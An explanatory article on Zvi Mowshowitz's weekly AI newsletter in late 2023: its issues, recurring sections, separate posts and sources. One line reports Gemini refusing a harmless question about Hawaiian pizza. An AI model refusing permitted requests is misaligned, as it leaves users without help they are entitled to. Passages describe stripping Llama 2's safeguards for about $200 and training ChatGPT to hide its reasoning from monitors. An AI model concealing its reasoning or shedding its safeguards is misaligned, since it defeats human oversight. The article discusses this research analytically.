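# Zvi Mowshowitz's weekly AI newsletter, October to December 2023: structure, sources and readers

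## What was the newsletter, and what did it publish in late 2023?

Zvi Mowshowitz's AI newsletter is a series of long weekly posts, numbered "AI #1", "AI #2" and so on, that collect and comment on the week's news and arguments about artificial intelligence. The series began in February 2023, and thirteen issues, AI #32 to AI #44, came out between 5 October and 28 December that year. In those months the US president signed an executive order on AI, the British government held an international summit on AI safety, and the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive and then took him back. Mowshowitz writes as someone worried about existential risk from AI, meaning the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future, but much of each issue is about smaller things, such as new products, studies, court rulings, job openings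 and jokes.

### The writer and the start of the series

Mowshowitz came to AI from outside machine learning. Clearer Thinking (2023), a podcast that interviewed him that December, introduced him as a rationalist thinker who had worked as a professional trader and game designer. Rationalists, in this sense, belong to a loose community that formed around blogs in the late 2000s, cares about reasoning under uncertainty and took an early interest in the dangers of advanced AI. Before those jobs, he was a well-known professional player of the card game Magic: The Gathering and also wrote about it. His blog, Don't Worry About the Vase, covers whatever he is thinking about, from child-rearing to finance.

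From 2020, Mowshowitz's blog centred on a weekly post about Covid-19. As news coverage shifted from the pandemic to chatbots, he adopted the same format for AI. The first AI issue was subtitled "Sydney and Bing", after the erratic chatbot that Microsoft had just built into its search engine. The new series kept the weekly schedule (soon settled on Thursdays), the subtitle after a colon, the recurring headings, and the practice of quoting a source and responding immediately. Its titles had a running number instead of a date.

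The newsletter kept fairly strictly to AI. Mowshowitz opened *AI #33*, written in the days after the Hamas attack on Israel, by saying that the week had been rough for nearly everyone and that here he would stick to AI. He made only small exceptions and labelled them. For example, a job notice in *AI #36* begins with "Not AI".

### Where the issues appeared

Mowshowitz published each issue on two copies of his blog, one on the newsletter service Substack and one on WordPress. He also posted the same text on LessWrong, where it had a separate comment section. LessWrong is the discussion forum of the rationalist community, and much writing on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what people intend) first appears there. Readers vote posts up or down, and a post's score in points is the sum of those votes, with established users' votes weighing more. The site also shows an estimated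 reading time beside each title.

The same posts are also on GreaterWrong (2023), an alternative interface to LessWrong. Its listings show everything on the forum by date, with the time of posting, points, comments and reading time, and show the WordPress copy as the source of the cross-posts. LessWrong's editors and users file the series under the site's *Newsletters* tag, along with the bulletins of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Center for AI Safety.

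### The thirteen issues

The reading times and points below come from the listings for late October (GreaterWrong), the end of November (GreaterWrong) and December. Points change slightly as more readers vote. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Issue | Date (2023) | Title | Reading time | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI #32 | 5 October | Lie Detector | – | – |
| AI #33 | 12 October | Cool New Interpretability Paper | – | – |
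| AI #34 | 19 October | Chipping Away at Chip Exports | – | – |
| AI #35 | 26 October | Responsible Scaling Policies | 55 min | 66 |
| AI #36 | 2 November | In the Background | – | – |
| AI #37 | 9 November | Moving Too Fast | – | – |
| AI #38 | 16 November | Let's Make a Deal | – | – |
| AI #39 | 23 November | The Week of OpenAI | – | – |
| AI #40 | 30 November | A Vision from Vitalik | 42 min | 53 |
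| AI #41 | 7 December | Bring in the Other Gemini | – | – |
| AI #42 | 14 December | The Wrong Answer | 54 min | 67 |
| AI #43 | 21 December | Functional Discoveries | 49 min | 52 |
| AI #44 | 28 December | Copyright Confrontation | 43 min | 54 |

All thirteen dates are Thursdays, including Thanksgiving and the Thursday after Christmas. The subtitle usually refers to one item and is a poor guide to the rest. For instance, "A Vision from Vitalik" is about an essay by Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, on which technologies to speed up and which to hold back.

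An ordinary issue ran to roughly 12,000 words, about a sixth of a full-length book. This estimate is based on two methods that give slightly different results. The five known reading times range from 42 to 55 minutes, which at 250 words a minute is 10,500 to 13,750 words. Dividing the number of characters on an archived page by six, the average length of an English word with its space, gives about 11,000 words for AI #36, 12,000 for AI #44, 14,000 for AI #43 and 15,000 for AI #33.

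For AI #43 and AI #44, where both methods apply, the character count gives an estimate about 15 per cent higher. Readers' comments at the foot of the archived pages may explain part of the difference, and the assumed reading speed may explain more. The character count also misses some words, because Mowshowitz often pasted in tweets as images. In the text of *AI #39*, for example, the phrase "A good perspective:" leads straight to his reply because he was replying to an image.

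Mowshowitz himself thought the issues were too long. Introducing *AI #41* in December, he admitted that he was not cutting material fast enough to keep up with the news, and advised readers short of time to go to the sections that interested them.

### What left the weekly issue

When there was too much news for the weekly issue, Mowshowitz mainly relied on separate posts, which were articles outside the numbered series on one event or document. He was already doing this in July, when he came back from a few days in Seattle to more news than he could absorb. In *AI #21* he set aside four stories: the release of Meta's model Llama 2, the plans of Elon Musk's company x.AI, a magazine profile of the AI developer Anthropic, and the claim that GPT-4 was getting worse. Each would get its own post or wait a week, depending on what he found when he looked into it.

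The practice started partly as a way to handle overflow. By the autumn other reasons mattered more, chiefly whether a subject needed a close reading and whether the facts were known yet. The clearest example of waiting for the facts is the European Union's AI Act. Negotiators reached a compromise on it in early December, but Mowshowitz deliberately left it out of *AI #42*. He wrote that press coverage had been terrible at explaining what the law contained, and that he preferred to wait until somebody knew, even if that meant reading the whole text himself, which he begged to be spared.

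Important stories did not always get their own post. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement on 27 December, and Mowshowitz covered the suit in the next day's issue, which he named after it.

Responsible scaling policies show how long the wait could be. Under such a policy, a developer commits to tie further scaling or deployment to safety measures that match a model's measured capabilities. The idea came from ARC Evals, a group that tests models for dangerous abilities, and Anthropic had put a version into effect, according to GreaterWrong's *Responsible Scaling Policies* (2023). LessWrong users debated these policies heavily in the second half of October. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called them "pauses done right" on 14 October, and Siméon Campos replied on 25 October that they were, in effect, risk management done wrong. Paul Christiano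 and Holden Karnofsky, both prominent in AI safety, published long assessments within days.

Mowshowitz named AI #35 after responsible scaling policies while the debate over them was under way. A week later he judged that he had not looked closely enough, that others had gone into more detail, and that the context had moved on, and he promised to return to the subject. The resulting post, "On 'Responsible Scaling Policies'", appeared about a month later, on 5 December, and takes 37 minutes to read. The first round of the argument was over by then, so he could consider the whole exchange, which a Thursday deadline would not have allowed.

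### AI #36 and "everything else"

The promise came in the introduction to AI #36, the 2 November issue, which shows the division of labour most clearly. Two large events happened that week. On 30 October President Biden signed an executive order that required, among other things, developers of the most powerful models to report their training runs and safety tests to the government. On 1 and 2 November the British government hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on the risks of the most advanced AI.

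Mowshowitz had already published two posts on the order, one going through its text and one collecting other people's reactions. He left the summit and the scaling policies for later posts, and AI #36 was to cover everything else. He told readers that if they read only one thing that week, it should be the post on the order rather than AI #36.

The remainder still ran to about 11,000 words, under a table of contents with 22 entries. The issue opens with what he calls mundane utility, meaning AI's everyday practical uses rather than its largest promises and dangers. Here that included advice on when a cheaper model than GPT-4 is good enough, and a survey in which three quarters of the students who used AI said they would probably keep using it if their college banned it. OpenAI had just let ChatGPT users upload PDF files, which undercut start-ups selling that feature, and Mowshowitz thought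 investors who had backed many of them needed to learn about diversification. A judge had thrown out most of a copyright case that artists had brought against the company Stability AI. A think tank had announced that 4.4 million jobs in California were at significant risk of automation. Mowshowitz objected that the figure came with no date and no prediction anyone could check, and that most of the detailed work behind it was therefore wasted.

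The excluded events still came up indirectly in other sections. One section exists only because the Associated Press reported that Biden's worries about AI had grown after he watched a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI as its villain. Mowshowitz revised his review of the film upwards, citing its historical importance, and published the review as a separate post on LessWrong. Another section covers OpenAI's new team for studying catastrophic risks from its models, called Preparedness, which the company had announced as part of its contribution to the summit. OpenAI published a full Preparedness Framework on 18 December, and three days later Mowshowitz covered it in a separate 21-minute post.

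Moving the week's biggest stories to separate posts kept AI #36 near its usual length. Including them could have doubled it.

### The OpenAI crisis

On 17 November, OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive, and he got the job back after four days of corporate politics and negotiation, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #27*. The board said only that he had been less than candid with it, and Columbia Journalism Review noted that it did not explain how. A weekly digest is badly suited to a story that changes by the hour, so Mowshowitz did not wait for his Thursday issue. He published a timeline, "OpenAI: Facts from a Weekend", on Monday 20 November, and an attempt to explain the struggle, "OpenAI: The Battle of the Board", that Wednesday.

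Mowshowitz opened AI #39, published on 23 November, by saying that the affair "dominated everything else this week". He sent readers to the two posts first but also covered the crisis in the issue itself, whereas he had tried to keep the executive order out of the weekly newsletter. His one-paragraph summary was that Altman had given the board reasons to fire him and was seeking to consolidate power, that the board acted almost without explanation, and that Altman then rallied the investors and 97 per cent of the staff until the directors gave way. He then covered the latest news, including a disputed Reuters report that an algorithm called Q* had alarmed some researchers before the dismissal. A prediction market he had set up put the chance that the report was substantially true at 29 per cent.

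He also drew a lesson for AI risk. The board had faced intense pressure even though it hadn't tried to shut down any existing AI system, and he asked whether anyone would dare to try once AI was built into the economy and people liked it.

The rest of the issue is thin. The archived page is about 34,000 characters including comments, or fewer than 6,000 words, around half the normal length. It shows signs of haste, such as "Brad" for Bret Taylor, a new director, and two different versions of the title of Mowshowitz's own post. Mowshowitz had focused on the separate posts that week, and the issue mainly supplemented them.

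He went on handling the story this way. "OpenAI: Altman Returns" came out on 30 November, about three hours before AI #40, and GreaterWrong lists "OpenAI: Leaks Confirm the Story" on 12 December. With those two, the crisis had four posts of its own in just over three weeks. The main separate posts on AI that quarter were these:

| Date (2023) | Separate post | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 1 November | On the Executive Order | The text of Biden's order |
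| 1 November | Reactions to the Executive Order | Responses to the order |
| 7 November | On the UK Summit | Bletchley Park |
| 20 November | OpenAI: Facts from a Weekend | Altman's dismissal |
| 22 November | OpenAI: The Battle of the Board | Causes of the dismissal |
| 30 November | OpenAI: Altman Returns | The settlement and new board |
| 5 December | On "Responsible Scaling Policies" | Developers' safety commitments |
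| 6 December | Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists | The movement to speed AI up |
| 7 December | Gemini 1.0 | Google's new model |
| 12 December | OpenAI: Leaks Confirm the Story | New reporting on the crisis |
| 21 December | On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | OpenAI's risk policy |

None of these dates is in October, when the weekly issue carried nearly all of his AI coverage. By December, reading everything took much longer. The issue and the post on the Preparedness Framework on 21 December would together take 70 minutes to read, by GreaterWrong's estimates.

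He covered other subjects in separate series and posts, including a roundup on childhood in October (GreaterWrong), a general monthly roundup on 19 December (GreaterWrong), and an update on Balsa, his policy non-profit. The longest of these, a 97-minute read, was a review of *Going Infinite*, Michael Lewis's book about the fallen cryptocurrency magnate Sam Bankman-Fried. It came out on 24 October and scored 242 points (GreaterWrong), compared with 66 for the AI issue two days later.

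## What did the recurring sections contain?

Mowshowitz opened each issue with a few paragraphs reporting the week's main news and giving his opinion of it. In the introduction to *AI #44*, on 28 December, he wrote that the New York Times would probably win its copyright suit against OpenAI unless they settled. A week earlier, in *AI #43*, he wrote that OpenAI's new paper on supervising stronger models had underwhelmed him and that the company's Preparedness Framework was much better than he had expected.

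A numbered table of contents came next. Each entry had a heading and a comment of a few words, which could be a summary, a verdict or a joke. In *AI #43*, the comment on "People Are Worried About AI Killing Everyone" was "Is the Pope worried? Yes." The comment on the opposing section was "Kasparov". Mowshowitz used bold type to mark the sections he thought most important that week, as he explained in *AI #27* at the end of August.

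The body then moved roughly from AI's practical uses that week to the risk that AI would kill people, and ended with jokes. The table follows that order for five issues, including *AI #41* of 7 December. "Reworded" means that Mowshowitz changed the heading but kept the subject, and a question mark means that the entry is unknown.

| Recurring heading | #36 | #37 | #41 | #43 | #44 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
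| Language Models Offer Mundane Utility | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Language Models Don't Offer Mundane Utility | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| GPT-4 Real This Time | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| Fun with Image Generation | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Deepfaketown and Botpocalypse Soon | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| They Took Our Jobs | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Get Involved | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
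| Introducing | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| In Other AI News | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Quiet Speculations | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| The Quest for Sane Regulations | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| The Week in Audio | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Rhetorical Innovation | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Open Source AI is Unsafe and Nothing Can Fix This | yes | yes | no | no | reworded |
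| Aligning a Smarter Than Human Intelligence is Difficult | yes | yes | yes | yes | reworded |
| People Are Worried About AI Killing Everyone | yes | ? | yes | yes | no |
| Other People Are Not As Worried About AI Killing Everyone | no | ? | yes | yes | no |
| Please Speak Directly Into This Microphone | yes | ? | no | no | yes |
| The Lighter Side | yes | ? | yes | yes | yes |

Mowshowitz seems to have dropped a heading whenever he had too little to put under it, and he dropped the most from the issue between Christmas and New Year. The headings were otherwise stable. Most were already in *AI #27*, and many were still in *AI #64* the following spring.

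### One-off sections

Mowshowitz gave a story its own heading when it needed more than a paragraph but not a separate post. He usually put it beside the recurring section it would otherwise have belonged to. In *AI #36*, the section on Biden and *Mission: Impossible* sits between image generation and deepfakes. The copyright suit is in the same place in *AI #44*, right after complaints that the image generator Midjourney could reproduce famous film stills almost exactly.

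Some of these headings appeared in more than one issue. "Going Nuclear" began in *AI #43* with the news that Microsoft was training a language model to help with licence applications for small nuclear reactors. One successful application had run to 12,000 pages, with two million pages of supporting material, and had cost about half a billion dollars. Mowshowitz was delighted that this work might be automated. Andrew Critch and Connor Leahy, who worry about AI as he does, were appalled at the use of AI in anything related to nuclear safety. He brought the heading back a week later to reply that writing useless paperwork was not the same as running the plant.

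A one-off section could also replace a recurring one. *AI #44* has no "Quest for Sane Regulations" but has a long section on a United Nations report about governing AI, which Mowshowitz advised most readers to skip or skim. He complained that the report's chapter on risks did not mention existential risk.

### Everyday uses

"Language Models Offer Mundane Utility" collected reports of what people had managed to do with chatbots, from anecdotes to field experiments. In one experiment, covered in *AI #44*, researchers randomly assigned 640 small-business owners in Kenya to receive either a GPT-4 adviser on WhatsApp or a standard business guide. Over five months, access to the adviser had no effect on average, but it raised the results of owners who were already doing well by just over 20 per cent and lowered those of weaker ones by about 10 per cent. Earlier studies had mostly found that AI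 helped weak performers catch up. Mowshowitz suspected that the results differed because of the task, since a chatbot can draft a report for someone, but its advice is only useful to a person who can tell when it is bad.

The companion section, "Language Models Don't Offer Mundane Utility", covered failures, refusals and unimpressed users. According to *AI #43*, Google's new Gemini model could refuse to answer a question about why people hate Hawaiian pizza. *AI #36* describes a grandfather who asked for a picture of the moon over an ocean and complained that the moon was in the wrong place. Mowshowitz could not understand how anyone could see a machine draw pictures on demand and be unimpressed.

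"GPT-4 Real This Time", a pun on "for real this time", covered OpenAI's releases and the rumours about them. In December, a rumour spread that the company had quietly launched GPT-4.5. Mowshowitz sided in *AI #43* with an OpenAI employee, posting under the name Roon, who had mocked the idea. "Fun with Image Generation" covered AI image tools. When critics accused Midjourney of copying film stills, Mowshowitz replied in *AI #44* that users had asked for those images, and that countless copies were already online. He still thought training on artists' work raised serious questions about permission and payment.

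He liked these tools and wanted better ones, but by calling their usefulness "mundane" he ranked it below what he expected AI to do later. Someone who thinks AI will remain an ordinary technology would say that everyday uses matter most. An illustrator whose work was used as training data might also object to calling image generation "fun".

### Fakes and jobs

The section "Deepfaketown and Botpocalypse Soon" was less alarming than its title. Mowshowitz usually thought that people wanted crude fakes that suited what they already believed, so better technology would not change much for the time being. In AI #37, on 9 November, he discussed a prediction by Dominic Cummings, a former chief adviser to the British prime minister, that swarms of fake content were coming soon. Mowshowitz doubted that within a year there would be too much of it to check, at least for people who cared whether something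 was true.

Mowshowitz took more seriously the tools that help people pretend to have read someone's work. Patrick McKenzie, who writes about software and finance, had found one that read a person's published work and wrote a passable review of it, probably so that the sender could flatter the author by email. One of McKenzie's readers asked for the link because the tool would help people reach out to strangers. Mowshowitz objected in AI #36 that showing you have read someone's work is meaningful only because it takes effort. If everyone can fake that effort, he argued, busy people will stop trusting the signal, and whatever replaces it may be worse.

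The heading "They Took Our Jobs" echoes a catchphrase of angry workers in the cartoon *South Park*. The items were often about a period in which AI helps workers before it replaces them. AI #37 describes a proposal for screenwriters to keep creative control by using AI to make a rough version of a film and show studios that it works. Mowshowitz found this plausible for some years, after which he thought AI would be better than the writers too. A reader who had just lost work to a chatbot could fairly object to the heading's joke and to how quickly he turned to the long-term effects.

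### Notices, forecasts and policy

The "Get Involved" section listed jobs and grants, such as the $10 million OpenAI offered in December for outside research on controlling superhuman AI. "Introducing" covered new products and discoveries. The most important one in *AI #43* was a new class of antibiotics. Researchers tested 39,312 compounds in the laboratory, trained neural networks on the results, and used the networks to screen 12 million more. They then tested 283 of the candidates, and one of the resulting classes worked against drug-resistant bacteria in mice. Mowshowitz called this excellent news and also a scary sign of what AI could do in science. He was angry that the paper was published almost two years after it was submitted.

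"In Other AI News" covered news that didn't fit the other sections, and Mowshowitz did not try to be neutral in it. When Meta, IBM and others formed an alliance to promote open-source AI, he wrote in *AI #41* that their "dedication to doing the worst possible thing was already clear".

In "Quiet Speculations", Mowshowitz discussed forecasts, paying as much attention to how people reached their numbers as to the numbers. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson put the chance of a sudden AI takeover that dooms humanity at 2 per cent. He explained, half joking, that he had taken the geometric mean of his rationalist friends' 50 per cent and his other friends' 0.1 per cent so that both groups would sneer at him equally. In *AI #43*, Mowshowitz advised readers to ignore the figure because it reflected Aaronson's social circle and not his expertise. By contrast, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gave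 a 70 per cent chance that larger models and steady technical improvements would produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people in all areas, by 2040. In *AI #44*, Mowshowitz called that estimate reasonable enough that he felt no urge to bet on either side.

Mowshowitz called the policy section "The Quest for Sane Regulations", taking for granted that AI needed rules and that many of the proposed ones were bad. In AI #36, he attacked a California bill on algorithmic discrimination because its definitions were broad enough to cover a spreadsheet. In the same section, he dismissed a column in which the economist Tyler Cowen told Congress not to regulate AI at all. Cowen's supporters could complain that the heading presupposed he was wrong.

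Matthew Syed objected from the other direction, arguing in *The Times* that governments were incapable of regulating AI sensibly and that only a full moratorium would do. Mowshowitz conceded in *AI #37* that Syed might be right. Mowshowitz judged a rule sane mainly by whether it would help prevent extinction. In *AI #43* he called it crazy to apply competition law strictly to AI companies, because they could not then agree to slow down. People who worry mainly about those companies' power would see preventing such agreements as a reason to enforce the law.

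In "The Week in Audio," Mowshowitz recommended podcasts, sometimes before hearing them. In AI #36 he praised Patel's questioning of Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, although he thought Legg's ideas for making AI safe were doomed. He also recommended Patel's three-hour interview with Paul Christiano, which he had been too busy to listen to.

### How people argue about the risk

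"Rhetorical Innovation" covered new ways of arguing about existential risk and debates over how to argue about it. Mowshowitz believed the case for worry was sound but that people kept failing to communicate it, so he was always looking for better wording. He quoted allies and opponents, and in AI #36 he included a tweet from the frozen-meat brand Steak-umm that expressed surprise at agreeing with Elon Musk that AI safety was vital.

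This section also included opponents' substantive arguments. Nora Belrose, a machine-learning researcher, put the chance that humans would survive AGI and stay in control at 99 per cent. She also criticised people on her own side who dismissed the risk just by calling it hypothetical, because she thought there were much better arguments. Mowshowitz respected her for this. In *AI #43* he linked to her reasons and wrote that they were not good arguments but were at least actual arguments. He did not explain there what was wrong with them. Readers who found Belrose persuasive would have wanted that explanation, and might have resented seeing her case in a section on rhetoric.

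### Open-weight models

The section with the bluntest heading, "Open Source AI is Unsafe and Nothing Can Fix This", is about open-weight models. Mowshowitz argues that a developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has the weights can cheaply and permanently train the refusals away. Releasing the weights therefore also means releasing every version that others can make from them.

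The example in AI #36 came from a hackathon at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where participants questioned an altered version of Meta's Llama 2. Removing the model's safeguards cost only about $200, and the altered version would discuss how to recreate the 1918 influenza virus. Critics said the problem was the published papers that the information came from. Mowshowitz was happy to ban such research, but he thought the model still made a difference. Experts could already find the information with effort, he argued, but a model without safeguards would help far more people, including terrorist groups that had tried to make biological weapons and failed for lack of skill.

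In AI #37, Mowshowitz sketched an experiment to measure how much an unrestricted model would help people produce a dangerous agent. Some teams would get the model and others would not, and all would have the same time and money. Since nobody should run that test, he suggested replacing the agent with a harmless compound that was equally hard to make. He doubted that the result would change many minds, and wanted sceptics to commit in advance to what would change theirs.

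One LessWrong commenter on AI #32 shared Mowshowitz's concern about AI but thought he was wrong to focus on open source. The commenter argued that limits on training very large models would cover Meta anyway, and that singling out open source made safety advocates look like they were bullying small developers. The commenter also thought supporters of openness would probably change their minds once they saw real misuse. Mowshowitz replied that open models needed stricter limits than closed ones, and that it was better to prepare before a crisis than after it.

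The phrase "Nothing Can Fix This" also slightly overstated his position, since the section in *AI #37* begins with a partial remedy, letting outside researchers study closed models as thoroughly as they can study open ones. By *AI #44* the heading had become "AI With Open Model Weights Is Unsafe and Nothing Can Fix This", which at least names the feature the argument depends on.

### Alignment research

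The most technical material was under "Aligning a Smarter Than Human Intelligence is Difficult". The longest example is the discussion in *AI #43* of OpenAI's paper on weak-to-strong generalisation, which is about how people could supervise an AI smarter than they are. The researchers replaced the human supervisors with a small model of about GPT-2's ability, trained on correct answers. They had this model label new examples, then trained GPT-4 on those labels, including the wrong ones. GPT-4 did better than the small model and almost reached the level of GPT-3.5.

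Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known proponent of the view that advanced AI will probably kill everyone, said he would have predicted the result. If the teacher's errors are random, a capable student will learn the pattern and ignore the noise. Mowshowitz agreed that the result was unsurprising but saw value in a concrete set-up that others could build on. He worried about errors that are not random. If human graders are consistently fooled about something, the model will learn to give the answers they believe, and those answers will move further from the truth as the model meets new situations. Jan Leike, who helped to lead the OpenAI team, hoped to catch lies with many separate consistency checks. Mowshowitz thought that these would help at first and then favour models that had learned to pass them.

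He made this point about selection repeatedly. AI #36 covers an experiment by Fabien Roger of Redwood Research, a safety group, who trained ChatGPT to hide its reasoning inside an innocent-looking sentence. The hidden reasoning improved its answers, although having another model paraphrase the text removed nearly all of the encoded reasoning. Mowshowitz concluded that punishing visible bad reasoning would teach a model to conceal it. He had said much the same in AI #32 about a lie detector for language models. He added that even an honest AI could beat humans if it was clever enough. He said he had once played the negotiation game Diplomacy on the understanding that everyone would attack him if he broke his word, and had still won or shared the win most of the time.

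A LessWrong commenter replied that a model that cannot see its own internal workings would struggle to learn to fool a detector that reads them. Researchers such as Leike could also object that Mowshowitz was judging early experiments by whether they would hold up against a superintelligence. Mowshowitz partly accepted this, because he expected OpenAI's methods to fail in ways that good experiments would reveal.

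He sometimes varied the heading for effect. *AI #41* has a section called "Aligning a Human Level Intelligence Is Still Difficult", with the description "Sam Altman" in the table of contents.

### The worried, the unworried and the microphone

"People Are Worried About AI Killing Everyone" tracked who had voiced concern about AI, but not all of them were worried about extinction. *AI #43* included Pope Francis because he had called for a binding treaty on AI. Mowshowitz acknowledged that the Pope was mainly concerned about weapons and decisions made by algorithms, and that he himself had found no explicit mention of extinction. The same section cited a survey in which the median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 was 15 per cent. Only 32 per cent of respondents worried even a fair amount about AI, though, and Mowshowitz noted that people did not live as if they believed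 their own estimates. A sceptic could say that the heading presented many different worries as support for one thesis.

"Other People Are Not As Worried About AI Killing Everyone" was usually the weaker half of the pair. In *AI #43*, Mowshowitz gives two sentences to Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, who insists that AI will always be a tool. Mowshowitz finds him "deeply conceptually confused". Belrose, a much stronger opponent, appears several sections away, so anyone who read only this section would have got a poor idea of the case against Mowshowitz.

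"Please Speak Directly Into This Microphone" was for people who, in Mowshowitz's view, had openly admitted what their critics accused them of. AI #36 featured Aravind Srinivas, chief executive of the search company Perplexity, who had complained about having to explain computing thresholds to Vice President Kamala Harris "instead of actually building AGI". Mowshowitz took this as a confession, because he wanted the executive order to slow down people in a hurry to build AGI. Srinivas could have answered that he was complaining about officials who did not understand the technology.

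Mowshowitz treated Daniel Faggella, who writes about what might come after humanity, less fairly. *AI #36* quotes him as hoping for a posthuman future while warning that a rush to AGI would put that future at great risk. Eight weeks later, the whole microphone section in *AI #44* is one sentence that describes him as advocating the destruction of everything Mowshowitz values and omits his warning about rushing.

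Every issue in the table whose ending is known finished with "The Lighter Side", and many of the jokes were about the same dispute. AI #36 has a harmless one about OpenAI's transcription software, which tended to transcribe silence as "thank you for watching", apparently because it had learned from YouTube. The section's main item in AI #43 is a satire by the blogger Scott Alexander, in which a woman living in Kyiv denies that there is a war in Ukraine. She says that believing in Russians is bad for young people's mental health and a kind of cult.

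## Where did the material come from, and how did he use it?

Most of what Mowshowitz quoted came from Twitter, a name he kept using after the site became X in July 2023. Tweets make up 45 of the 56 quotations in AI #36.

That count covers every passage by someone else that he set apart from his own prose. Each block under a speaker's name counts once, and so does a document he quoted in several pieces. It leaves out phrases quoted within his own sentences, chatbot output, a mock film scene and his own film review. A short post by an individual counts as a tweet unless Mowshowitz named another source, so a few of the posts counted as tweets may have come from elsewhere.

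| Kind of source | Quotations in AI #36 | Examples, including works he cited without quoting |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 45 | 32 accounts, among them Elon Musk and Steak-umm |
| News outlets | 3 | Inside Higher Ed, Associated Press, New York Times |
| Podcasts and interviews | 2 | Nvidia's chief executive; Patel's interviews, cited only |
| Official documents | 2 | A California bill; a mission statement from ARIA, a British research agency |
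| Papers | 1 | A survey of alignment research; a RAND working paper, cited only |
| Company announcements | 1 | OpenAI on its Preparedness team |
| LessWrong posts | 0 | A dialogue by Zack Davis, cited only |
| Prediction markets | 0 | A Manifold market on whether he should try a book, cited only |
| Unsigned | 2 | A think tank's summary of its report; a parody of effective altruists |

Tweets are short, so the table overstates their share of the text. The longest quotation in the issue, at nearly 600 words, is from the California bill. But some of the other material came through Twitter. The Associated Press story about Biden's film night appears under a tweet in which someone swears at it, and Fabien Roger's experiment on hidden reasoning appears only as Roger's own Twitter summary.

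Mowshowitz quoted two people most often, Patrick McKenzie and Aravind Srinivas, with four tweets each. Quoting someone often did not mean he approved of them. All four of Srinivas's tweets are in the microphone section, and in one he compares AI safety researchers to a warrior in the *Bhagavad Gita* who loses his nerve before a battle. Mowshowitz quoted seven other accounts twice each, including those of Musk, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roon.

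### How he found it

Mowshowitz explained his reading method in *How To Best Use Twitter*, a guide from March 2022, when he was following the pandemic and the war in Ukraine. He used TweetDeck, a program that shows tweets in separate columns, because Twitter's ranking hid some posts, repeated others and gave him no way to know when he had finished. He sorted accounts into lists by subject, ideally with 20 to 100 members each, and preferred to read one subject at a time. Before following anyone, he looked through their posts and judged the average quality, but he thought a single tweet was reason enough to mute or block someone.

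He gave more detail in *Substack and Other Blog Recommendations*, written no earlier than 2025. By then he was reading every post from about 500 accounts, and these posts and the articles he found through them made up most of his reading. His next richest source of links was Marginal Revolution, the blog of the economists Tyler Cowen and Alex Tabarrok. For LessWrong, he advised readers to look at recent posts with at least 200 points (AI #36 had 45) and those the site's editors had picked out.

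Mowshowitz's habits may have changed between AI #36 and the later guide, but the issue fits the guide's description. The guide also gives a reason for relying so heavily on Twitter. He wanted his AI posts to save people from having to read AI Twitter or other AI blogs at all.

### The form of an item

Typically, Mowshowitz gave a link or a quotation under the speaker's name, explained it briefly and said what he thought. In AI #36, for instance, he quotes Suhail, the founder of the image company Playground AI, on how fast computer chips are improving. Nvidia's H100 could do 67 trillion calculations a second, against 19.5 trillion for its predecessor, the A100, and the next chip was supposed to be another 70 per cent better. Mowshowitz replies that Suhail would see this as a reason to fight any cap on computing power, while Mowshowitz himself thinks it makes a cap urgent. He calls this strong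 disagreement "and also common ground".

Some items were much shorter. He gave the RAND paper one line, saying that there are 40 ways to steal a model's weights. Others began with his verdict so that readers could skip the rest. In *AI #43* he labelled a Quillette article on the OpenAI crisis "Included for completeness, but highly ignorable".

Some of the material was rumour, and Mowshowitz had to decide whom to believe. He took Roon's word that there was no secret GPT-4.5 because he saw no reason for Roon, an OpenAI employee, to bluff. He also argued that a leak about "GPT-4.5-turbo" made no sense before GPT-4.5 was out, since OpenAI used "turbo" for the cheaper, refined version of a model it had already released.

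He also changed his mind in the middle of an item and left both opinions in. In the same issue, Mowshowitz quotes the launch announcement for Digi, an app offering AI romantic companions, and comments that the animation looks smooth and the voice is not bad. He then cites other people's clips and reports, in which the app looks worse than in the advertisement and responds slowly, and concludes that the company was bluffing. He doesn't say that he tried the app himself.

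### The California bill

Mowshowitz took more care with legal texts than with most other material. In AI #36, he pasted in the definitions from AB-331, the California bill on algorithmic discrimination, and most of the duties it would impose.

The bill defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set, and Mowshowitz argued that an Excel spreadsheet meets that definition. The bill would apply to anyone using such a tool for a "consequential decision", which he took to mean almost any decision that affects another person. From January 2025 a user would have to write a yearly assessment of each tool, covering its purpose, data, possible harms to protected groups and the safeguards against them. The user would also have to notify everyone affected and maintain a risk management programme. Mowshowitz called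 it "an absurdly bad bill", though he doubted that California would enforce all this literally.

The definitions he quotes are narrower than his summary of them, as a reader can see from the issue itself. An "automated decision tool" has to be specifically developed and marketed, or specifically modified, to make consequential decisions or to be a controlling factor in them. A spreadsheet that an employer built to score job applicants might well qualify, but an ordinary spreadsheet that someone happened to consult probably would not. He also cut off the definition of a consequential decision just before its list of the areas covered, and that list limits the bill further. His complaint about paperwork still holds, since plenty of small organisations do build such spreadsheets, but "basically anyone who does anything ever" is an exaggeration.

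The bill never became law, and died in the Assembly in early 2024.

### The New York Times suit

Mowshowitz based his coverage of the copyright suit in *AI #44* mainly on a Twitter thread by Cecilia Ziniti, a lawyer who specialises in intellectual property and AI. He quoted one or two points at a time and responded as he went.

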